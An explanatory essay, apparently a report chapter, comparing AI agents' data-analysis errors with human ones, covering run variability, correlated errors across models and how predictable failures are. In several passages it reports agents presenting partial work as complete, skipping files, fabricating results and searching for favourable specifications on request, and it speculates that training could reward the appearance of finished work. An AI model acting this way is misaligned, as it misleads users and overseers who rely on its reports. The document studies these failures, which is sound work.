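A model can lose track of a job when the text becomes too long for its context window. Lee and colleagues think this is why the agent passed off its 50-article demonstration as the full analysis. Long texts can lower accuracy even when they fit. Ma and Liu cite an experiment by Du and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, although the models could still find the relevant information. But length can't be the whole explanation, because agents also skipped files in the billing service, which filled a tiny part of the window.

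Anthropic has direct evidence that instructions to be brief can worsen a model's work. It removed individual lines from Claude Code's instructions and found that the word limits had lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on one test. The test measured coding quality, though, so we don't know how much work the agents left undone. Users can easily create the same pressure. A manager who asks for a one-page summary of eight wards may get one that covers only the three most interesting.

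Limiting a model's reasoning saves time and money, but Anthropic acknowledges that more reasoning generally gives better output. An agent that reasons less may be more likely to edit a file without checking related ones. But a higher reasoning setting does not reliably prevent incomplete work. Smyth and colleagues ran the models with high reasoning effort, and most of the reviews were still incomplete.

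Training could also produce the behaviour by rewarding short work. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told *Fortune* that human raters tend to prefer long answers, which teaches models to write at length. Long answers are expensive, so developers also train models to be brief, and if they overcorrect, the model does less than the user asked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that companies train models to solve problems without using too much computing power. Both men gave informed opinions but no measurements.

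Suppose such a penalty works by giving an agent one point in training for each faulty file it finds and subtracting a small amount for each file it opens. If 5 of 80 files are faulty and the agent can't tell which without opening them, each file it opens adds 5/80 = 0.0625 points on average before the penalty. The agent therefore scores best by opening every file if the penalty is 0.05 points per file, but by opening none if it is 0.07. If only one file is faulty, any penalty above 0.0125 points makes opening none the best choice. A penalty that is harmless in most tasks could therefore discourage an agent from searching for the rare errors that a data check is meant to find.

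If the grader sees only the final report, and a report based on 11 files looks as complete as one based on 80, even a tiny penalty for each file opened gives the model a reason to open only 11.

Smyth and colleagues suggest another explanation that doesn't require a bad grader. If the training tasks are short enough, the model always does all the work before reporting that it has finished. It never appears to have finished a task without actually finishing it, so it could learn to aim for either the appearance or the work itself. The difference would appear only when a user gives it a job with hundreds of files. They did not test either explanation. Testing them would require training models on long tasks where the grader can check which files the agent opened.

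## How the models' errors compare with human ones

People make many of the same errors as the models, such as misreading columns, skipping files and favouring the specification that works. But Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI mistakes are much stranger, because they lack the patterns that make human mistakes predictable.

In their account, people mostly go wrong at the edge of what they know, so one mistake in calculus suggests others, and someone who is bad at calculus will often answer "I don't know". People also make more mistakes when tired or distracted. Societies have built checks around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments after an operation. A language model's mistakes seem to occur at random, and it sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

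The essay contains no measurements, and it acknowledges some similarities between the models' errors and human ones. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change the result of an opinion poll. Experiments and surveys now cover most of the essay's points for data analysis, and they support its claim about confidence better than its claim about randomness.

### People and models on the same tasks

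The largest direct comparison is a randomised experiment. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, find errors in its code or data, and propose robustness checks (further analyses that test whether a result holds up). Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

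| Result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The 37% figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The teams mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at events between February and November 2024, so the models were about two years older than today's. The AI-led teams also had to upload files to a chat window, whereas a current agent can open the files and run the code itself.

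The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as the human-only teams, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). Access to ChatGPT made teams worse at this task, but the experiment does not show why. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less tended to find fewer errors, although this trend was not statistically significant. If over-reliance on ChatGPT were the cause, we would expect those teams to find more.

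Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, compared the size of a newer model's errors with that of statisticians' errors. In a 2016 competition, teams of statisticians with PhDs had submitted nine scripts for estimating the effect of a treatment. The organisers, who knew the true effects because they had simulated the outcomes, ran each script on 7,700 datasets that the teams had not seen. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 separate scripts.

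Three of the 20 scripts crashed. Eight had typical errors similar to those of the middling human entries, but none matched the best. Another five had typical errors ranging from 3 to 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. For comparison, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would count as large. These five scripts contained subtle conceptual mistakes, such as reweighting the sample incorrectly. None of the human entries failed this badly.

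The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because each team presumably entered a script it believed in, while the researchers counted every script the model wrote. An error of billions of standard deviations is also easy to spot, and an agent that could see its own output might have fixed it. But 8 of these 20 scripts either crashed or were wildly wrong, so the quality of a typical script is little reassurance to a user who asks only once.

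### How errors relate to difficulty

Experiments show that people make more errors on harder tasks, and models often do too. In the study of eye patients, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected the patients more reliably when the plan spelled out who was eligible. Unlike people, models do not get tired, but long inputs can lower their accuracy.

Yet the same agent repeatedly included a variable despite an instruction in the plan to leave it out, which should have been easy to follow. Familiarity can also make a task harder for a model. Zhang and Li's agents followed the reversed evidence in their gene data much more often when meaningless codes replaced the gene names. A biologist would probably find the coded file harder to work with. The models went wrong where their prior knowledge was strongest, which is almost the opposite of the human pattern that Schneier and Sanders describe. However,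 the experiment tested only agents, so the contrast with biologists is only an argument.

Models' errors look more like people's on abstract puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that both fell into similar categories in similar proportions. However, a language model categorized the errors, and the puzzles are fairly different from data analysis.

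### What drives the errors

Models have picked up at least one bad statistical habit common among researchers, which is treating statistical significance as all-or-nothing. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested models for this habit in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, using questions that McShane and Gal had previously put to academic researchers.

In one question, 52% of patients recovered with drug A and 44% with drug B, and no earlier studies exist. Respondents have to say which drug gives a new patient the better chance of recovery, and only the p-value varies. If neither drug was favoured beforehand, the probability that A is better is about 1 − p/2. This is 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when p is 0.051, so answers should hardly change when p crosses 0.05. But researchers chose drug A much more often when the p-value was below 0.05. All five versions of ChatGPT tested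 did the same, as did all three versions of Gemini and most versions of Claude.

Another question was which group in a finished study had lived longer on average, when one had lived 8.2 months and the other 7.5. The p-value is irrelevant to this, but it affected the answers of researchers and of several models. The models' errors also differed from the researchers' in some ways. Adding "speaking only of the subjects who took part" to the options improved the models' answers considerably but made little difference to the researchers'. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes answered that the group with the higher average had lived for less time.

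McShane and colleagues think models learn the habit from text written by people who have it. Most of their tests date from August and September 2024 and required a one-letter answer, so newer models with room to reason may do better. But newer agents can still use the threshold to judge a hypothesis. In 2026, some of the plans that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for its analysis of immigration and social policy defined support for the hypothesis by counting significant estimates.

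Both people and models also respond to what someone hopes to find. The evidence for people is mostly observational and comes from surveys and from whether reporting errors tend to favor the hoped-for result. With models, researchers can change the hoped-for result and keep everything else the same.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this in 4,946 runs on three datasets, including the football data on red cards. They used four models and five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The other two told the agent to search for specifications that supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these added that the agent had to succeed and that the user did not care how.

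Even after an auditing model had removed the invalid analyses, the agents disagreed about whether the data supported each hypothesis, as the human teams had about the red cards. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible only modestly affected the agents' conclusions. In the human studies, analysts' prior beliefs also had little connection with their results.

Telling the agents to search had a much larger effect. The share of supportive conclusions differed between the sceptical and the most extreme instructions by 34 percentage points on a survey of American voters and by 66 points on an experiment with programmers. The human teams received no such instructions, so these studies cannot show whether people would comply as readily. The spread of results is not directly comparable either, because Bertran and colleagues told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, whereas the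 teams studying red cards had more freedom.

The models differed in how they responded. This table gives the share of runs that the auditor rejected, for example because the agent had made up results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty:

| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Hypothesis plausible | Told to search | Told to search and succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
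| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |

The auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been lenient towards its own work. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect of the instructions on the conclusions but did not eliminate it.

### Whether doubt shows

Someone who knows a task is beyond their ability can say so, and a reviewer then knows where to look. But people are often unaware of their errors, like the students who greatly underestimated the chance of a mistake in their spreadsheets.

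On the same competition task, both ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and the statisticians tended to overstate their certainty, the model by more. A method's 95% intervals should contain the true effect in about 95% of the datasets. For nearly all of the model's scripts, they contained it less often than that. Many of the statisticians' intervals also fell short, but according to Perrett and colleagues they generally came closer to 95% and were also narrower.

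This evidence concerns calculated intervals, and the evidence on wording is weaker. In focus groups after the reproduction experiment, participants complained about the model's overconfidence, but there were only 25 of them and they already knew the main results. Models also differ in how confident they sound. On OpenAI's factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more often than o4-mini.

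### A thousand runs are not a thousand analysts

Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, since a machine will not get annoyed. This helps with errors that vary between runs, but not with errors the model makes every time. If every run on the hospital file treats a blank readmission date as "stayed at home", when nobody followed up with some of these patients, the combined answer will contain the same error no matter how many runs there are.

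Suppose the error in a model's estimate has a part that is the same in every run and a part that varies. If the constant part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, the average of n runs is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent analysts, each as accurate as a single run. With 1,000 runs and ρ = 0.3, this comes to about 3.3 analysts. Adding more runs barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand runs measure very precisely what this model tends to conclude, but the truth may be different.

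Separate runs of the same model can make similar choices. In the study of eye patients, most runs that used the agent's own plan dropped the same cases. Of the 20 competition scripts by ChatGPT Codex 5.2, 19 used one of two families of methods. None used Bayesian additive regression trees, which Perrett and colleagues describe as consistently among the best methods for this kind of task.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) measured how much 150 Claude Code agents varied when testing six hypotheses about ten years of trading in one fund. Of these agents, 100 used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Claude Opus 4.6. The design followed a study of 164 teams of finance researchers. The agents disagreed because of the same kinds of choices as the human teams, but over a narrower range, and they didn't try some of the methods those teams had used.

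For the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Almost all of this spread came from whether the agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points, so the 150 agents produced little more information than two would have, one using each measure.

Sonnet and Opus preferred different measures, so using several models adds some variety. But models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.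 Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These figures could overstate how similar the models are. Some questions have a wrong option that would tempt almost anyone, and if the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often the pair would choose the same wrong answer to each question by chance. On a scale where 0 is this expected agreement and 1 is the maximum, the pairs whose writing had the most patterns in common averaged 0.17, and those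 with the least in common averaged 0.09.

These values are low, which suggests that much of the shared error comes from questions that mislead models in general. Someone who polls five models may therefore get the same wrong answer from all five. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a user might not know in advance which one that was.

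This agreement is evidence that models' errors are not random, because two models making random errors would choose the same wrong option no more often than chance. When a model makes a mistake that looks bizarre to a human reader, other models may make it too.

We know much less about how often people share mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and this makes errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half of the events happen and that two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25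 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

To show that models share more errors than people do, Spiro would need to calculate the same measure for individual human forecasters on the same questions.

Human analysts also share software and conventions, which can lead them to make the same errors, as when Excel converts gene names to dates. Their errors are therefore not fully independent either, but analysts differ in training and experience in ways that runs of one model do not.

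### What correction changes

A human analyst who learns of a mistake can remember it on the next project, although warnings do not always work. Converted gene names, for example, kept appearing even in the journal that had published a warning about them.

An agent can respond to a correction immediately but may not apply it in the next session. Kucharski's agent adjusted for multiple tests when he asked, but in a fresh session it again presented chance patterns as findings. This is a single observation, but it is to be expected, because a new session starts without the earlier conversation unless the product saves something from it.

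General advice can fail to correct a model even within a session. McShane and colleagues added the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values to their questions, including a warning against basing conclusions only on a threshold. This did not help the models and arguably made them worse. Teaching does not reliably correct people either. McShane and colleagues cite an older study in which 30 university teachers of statistics judged six false statements about a p-value, and only six of the teachers marked them all as false.

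Gao and Xiao gave the 150 trading agents written reviews by other models and let them revise their work, which also left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. When they then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank sharply, mostly because the agents imitated those reports. In earlier trial runs, before the researchers isolated them, agents had found and copied one another's results. If agents agree after seeing the same model-written report, their agreement is not independent evidence that the report is right.

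### What deters fabrication

Fear of losing their careers may deter scientists from making up data. The evidence for this is mainly arguments and surveys, and nobody can ethically run an experiment that tempts scientists to publish fraudulent results.

Unlike a human analyst, a model has no career to lose, but researchers can test how it responds to a rule against fabrication. In Zhu and colleagues' test, where the failure was easy to see, such a rule greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 5's false claims. A similar rule did not help Kaynar and colleagues' agents when a tool left out rows without reporting it.

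Bertran and colleagues told their agents not to fabricate anything, and the neutral instructions also told them to report only results they had generated from the data. The auditor still rejected some runs for hallucinated output. The paper does not count these runs separately, so the rejection rates in the table also include runs rejected for other reasons. The most extreme instructions were contradictory because they banned fabrication but demanded success by any means.

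A human analyst who is caught inventing a number has reason to be more careful afterwards, and colleagues will check that analyst's other work. When a reviewer catches an invented number in a model's output, the model will behave the same way with the next user unless the developer changes the model or its harness.

### Which differences have narrowed

The gap between models and humans has probably narrowed the most in reproducing published results. In 2024, 37% of Brodeur and colleagues' AI-led teams succeeded, compared with 94% of the human-only teams. In Alizadeh and colleagues' 2026 test, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of its tasks right using the data and code from 54 papers. The two studies used different papers and scoring, so the comparison does not prove that agents have caught up. It also does not show whether newer models would still make teams worse at finding major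 errors.

Models have improved more at some steps of an analysis than at others. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) classifies the first error in each failed analysis. Better models less often misunderstood the task or picked the wrong variables, but they continued to choose unsuitable methods and misdescribe how variables were related. Counting only the first error may exaggerate this contrast, because a mistake in the method is counted only if the model made no earlier error.

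Models from different companies make some of the same errors, perhaps partly because they learn from much of the same text. Better training has not obviously reduced the problem, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Many organisations also use the same few models. A human analyst who wrongly drops the patients exactly on a cut-off gives one hospital a wrong number, but if a popular model tends to do this, many hospitals could get numbers that are wrong in the same way, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

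## Why the failures are hard to predict

Different models often make the same errors, so the errors are not random. But this doesn't tell the hospital manager whether the analysis she is about to request will be wrong. She might want to know whether this run will fail, whether agents tend to fail at this kind of task, what a failure would look like, and whether next year's model will fail in the same way. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If we know that an agent gets an analysis wrong in three runs out of ten, we still don't know which three. If it drops patients whose values fall exactly on a cut-off every time, anyone who has noticed the mistake can predict it until a new model replaces the old one.

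### One request, run ten times

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much results vary when the request stays the same. They used 3,718 records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, with the missing values and inconsistent names typical of such files. The models had to write code that combined 12 yearly files, marked reappointments, calculated a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, regressed this rate on the number of appointments, and drew a chart.

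Cui and Alexander gave six models the five steps, either all in one request or one at a time, at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). They ran each of the 48 configurations ten times, though only 42 were distinct because GPT-5-mini does not let users change the temperature.

Most of the regressions showed no significant relationship, as did a human analysis of the same data. But the estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign, and runs with identical settings could produce substantially different results. A change of sign matters little when a slope is indistinguishable from zero, but a few of the single-request configurations produced t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) large enough to count as significant. Someone who ran the analysis only once might have reported a relationship that most other runs did not show.

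The estimates fell into clusters, mainly because the models prepared the data differently. For example, some scripts kept the 1.5% of records that did not name an organisation, and others dropped them. Scripts also sorted tied records differently, which affected the appointments they counted as a person's first. Cui and Alexander do not call all of these differences errors, because their own analysis was only one reasonable way to do the task.

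Some failures were far more regular than others. GPT-5.2 completed the regression in all 40 attempts when it received a single request. When it received the steps one at a time, it completed only 23 of 40, because each script needed the output of the previous one. Gemini Flash 3 also completed all 40 single-request attempts, but none of the step-by-step ones, because it mishandled a file path at the second step every time. A user could have predicted Gemini's failure after seeing it once or twice, but not which of GPT-5.2's attempts would fail.

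This was one task, and the models wrote their code without seeing its output. An agent that can inspect the output might fix a broken file path, but it would have less reason to reconsider how it sorted the records.

### How an early choice steers the rest

Temperature adjusts the model's probabilities before the software picks each token. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

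p^(1/T).

Suppose the model has to decide how to treat the blank readmission dates in the hospital file. It assigns 70% probability to code that counts them as "stayed at home" and 30% to code that counts them as unknown. (A real choice takes many tokens, but the principle is the same.) At temperature 1, about 30% of runs treat the blanks as unknown. At temperature 0.3, only about 6% do, and at temperature 0, none should. A low temperature therefore makes runs agree more, but it doesn't make them more accurate. If "stayed at home" is the wrong interpretation, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the share of runs with the error from 70% to 100%.

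Runs can differ even at temperature 0. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several technical causes, including rounding and the number of other requests a server is handling. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, the change in the last digit can determine which one the model outputs.

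Such a small difference can change the whole analysis because the chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the model counts the blanks as "stayed at home", it may create a column called "readmitted" with a zero for each of those patients. All its later code uses this column, where the blanks can no longer be told apart from real zeros. This also helps explain why the estimates form clusters. A few early choices separate the runs, and runs that make the same choices end up with nearly the same number.

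Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently agents succeed by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks involved customer service and general assistance, not statistics. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Average consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Many models were also sensitive to small changes in the wording of a request, although they handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well.

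### Fifty steps at 99%

Small error rates add up over the steps of an analysis, just as they do over the cells of a spreadsheet. If an agent performs 50 independent steps, each with 99% reliability, the probability that all of them succeed is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If an agent gets each step of a 50-step analysis right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 39% of its runs. At 95% reliability per step, that share would rise to about 92%, and at 99.9% it would fall to about 5%.

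Real steps are not independent, so these figures are a poor forecast for any particular analysis. One reason is that agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes half of them, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and its chance of finishing without an error from 61% to 78%. The mistakes that remain are disproportionately silent errors.

Mistakes also cluster in difficult files. Suppose that nine files in ten are clean, and an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on them, while the tenth is messy and it gets only 90.9% right. Its average reliability is still 99%, but its chance of getting all 50 steps right is now

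0.9 × 0.999⁵⁰ + 0.1 × 0.909⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86.

This is much better than 61%, but the agent will almost certainly make a mistake on the messy file. The average is therefore little help to a user who doesn't know which kind of file she has.

There is evidence that failures to follow instructions cluster in this way. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares how often a model follows a single instruction with how often it follows all ten in a set of similar versions. For instructions about word count, GPT-5 followed single instructions 96.0% of the time and all ten versions 88.0% of the time. If it had failed each version independently at the same rate, it would have followed all ten 66% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.1% and 40.0%, compared with 16% under independence. Both models' failures were concentrated in certain instructions, so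 knowing which ones a model often fails to follow should make its failures easier to predict.

### Hard tasks solved, easy tasks failed

A natural way to predict which tasks a model will fail is to ask how hard people find them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023. The tasks included addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. The researchers had asked people which ones they expected to be difficult.

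All the models did worse on tasks that were harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But there was almost no level of difficulty low enough for a model to be trusted completely. Models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more sometimes failed at "Add 3913 and 92", but might succeed when the user wrote "3913 + 92 =" instead. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly in tasks of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. The exception was easy science questions, on which GPT-4 was almost perfect.

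Early models often failed by giving no usable answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong one. People who checked the answers to difficult questions frequently missed the errors.

These models are old, and a current one should not struggle with four-digit addition. But the tasks that are hard for newer models still differ from those that are hard for people. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares people and models on word puzzles with spelling rules. Over 83% of people found the word "loll", but the models missed it 98.3% of the time. Models can also solve puzzles that people miss. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed.

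The mismatch is less surprising given that people and models find tasks difficult for different reasons. People struggle with long calculations because they can hold only a few numbers in mind, and with specialist methods because these take years to learn. A model has been trained on thousands of descriptions of these methods, but it processes text as tokens that often contain several letters, so it may have trouble working with the spelling of even a simple word.

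Something similar could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose suitable methods in the study of eye patients but repeatedly dropped the cases exactly on a cut-off. Textbooks explain when to use a Cox model, but not whether this particular study included patients exactly on the cut-off. A person needs more training to choose the method than to handle the cut-off, but the model may have learned from much more text about choosing methods.

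Errors on easy tasks are less common than some test results suggest. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers checked popular benchmarks by hand and removed the faulty questions. On most of the original benchmarks, wrong answer keys or badly written questions caused most of the models' apparent errors. After the cleaning, almost every model still made some genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark, including simple ones.

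### What people infer from a correct answer

People are used to judging one another's abilities from a few examples. If a job applicant explains a difficult regression well, an employer will reasonably assume they can calculate an average. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, Jessica Hullman points out that a human statistics consultant is also a black box, whose advice may depend on how and when a client asks. But she suggests the consultant may be easier to debug, because we might expect a person to work from a smaller set of principles.

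Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about its answers to others. They asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to another question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their minds, but some changes were predictable. For example, people who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic.

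Llama-2 70B, then a leading open model, sometimes failed unexpectedly. It correctly worked out where Claire was playing after a series of position changes in a football match, but failed an almost identical puzzle about her teammate Alice.

Such inferences can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 problems of each kind. If she realises that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, she gives it only the arithmetic problems, and it answers them all correctly. If the stronger model's success at multivariable calculus convinces her that it can do all mathematics, she gives it all 300 problems, and it gets the 100 single-variable calculus problems wrong.

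Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by training a small program to predict people's judgements and comparing its predictions with the answers of eight models. A model scored higher if people were predicted to trust its correct answers and distrust its wrong ones. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) when both counted equally, but the worst (0.379) when wrong answers counted so heavily that a user should rely on a model only if she was at least 99% sure of its answer.

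The last result is weaker than it sounds, because the best model at that threshold scored only 0.392. The study also predates the current models, and people may since have learned that models' abilities are uneven. But its main lesson still applies to data analysis. A manager who sees an agent write a sophisticated regression in seconds, for example, has learned little about whether it selected the right patients.

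### Why a new model needs new tests

A user who has learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next model. Test scores are a limited guide, because a model can do well on one benchmark and poorly on another that seems to measure the same ability. Claude Fable 5, for instance, described 73% of the tampered plots in bluffbench correctly but scored 16% on its more realistic successor.

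*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of competition problems. The developers of both benchmarks described them as tests of mathematical reasoning.

Such a gap is possible because a model's chance of success tends to fall along an S-shaped curve as a task becomes more demanding. It is high at first, drops steeply around the limit of the model's ability, and then levels off near zero. One simple curve of this kind is

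chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(2(d − a))),

where d is the demand of the task and a is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. The 2 sets how steep the drop is and is only an illustration. For a model with a = 4.5 and a new version with a = 5.5, the curve gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, with a demand of 3 | 95% | 99% |
| Realistic, with a demand of 5 | 27% | 73% |

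Both models look almost perfect on the simple benchmark, so it doesn't show how often the old model fails at realistic work or how much the new one has improved.

A score can also rise without any gain in ability if the questions were in the model's training text. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a benchmark's questions and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%, but it would score 60% on a new set of similar questions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this is one reason models do so well on questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. GPT-4o scored 98.3% on them. Developers can write new questions or keep them secret, but the new scores are then not directly comparable with the old ones.

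Some weaknesses have lasted longer than others. Across two years of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were considerably more accurate and broke fewer rules, but were only slightly more reliable overall. Their consistency from run to run had hardly improved. The next model will therefore probably also give different answers to the same request, but it is much harder to predict whether it will misread the same plot or drop the same patients.

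### What can be forecast

The type of failure is often easier to predict than its timing. When Kaynar and colleagues broke their agents' tools, the agents fabricated answers far more often after truncated results than after refused access. Early models given a famous dataset with a reversed column nearly always described the familiar trend. But these predictions require knowing that the fault is there, and a user who knew that a tool had returned half a table would fetch the other half.

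Asking a model how hard a task is may not reveal whether it will succeed. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings had little to do with whether they succeeded. Adding a misleading detail lowered their performance most on the tasks they had rated as easy, perhaps partly because they had often failed the hardest tasks already and had little room to do worse.

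Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after finishing each task. They distinguish calibration (whether stated confidence matches the success rate) from discrimination (whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures). An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

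The best evidence that failures are predictable comes from ADeLe, a method from Zhou and colleagues' 2026 paper. It rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as quantitative reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly.

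The score for discrimination, called AUROC, is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The last column of the table converts AUROC into the share of failures that someone would find by checking the fifth of answers rated most likely to be wrong. The conversion assumes that a fifth of all answers are wrong and that the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

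| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates | Failures among the riskiest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used to train the program | 0.84 | 1 point | 57% |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 52% |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | 45% |

The forecasts are clearly useful, since checking a random fifth of the answers would find only 20% of the failures. But on a new benchmark, the closest case to a new kind of work, more than half of the failures would be among the unchecked answers.

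Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Unlike AUROC, accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because always predicting success is also accurate if the model rarely fails. For example, OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 84.3% accurate for that model.

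The method has other limits for data analysis. Zhou and colleagues tested it on language models that answered written questions, not on agents that work through files for an hour, and they had few questions at the highest level of demand. One of the 20 benchmarks was called Data Analysis, but its questions varied too little in their demands on quantitative reasoning, formal knowledge or abstraction to measure any of the three properly.

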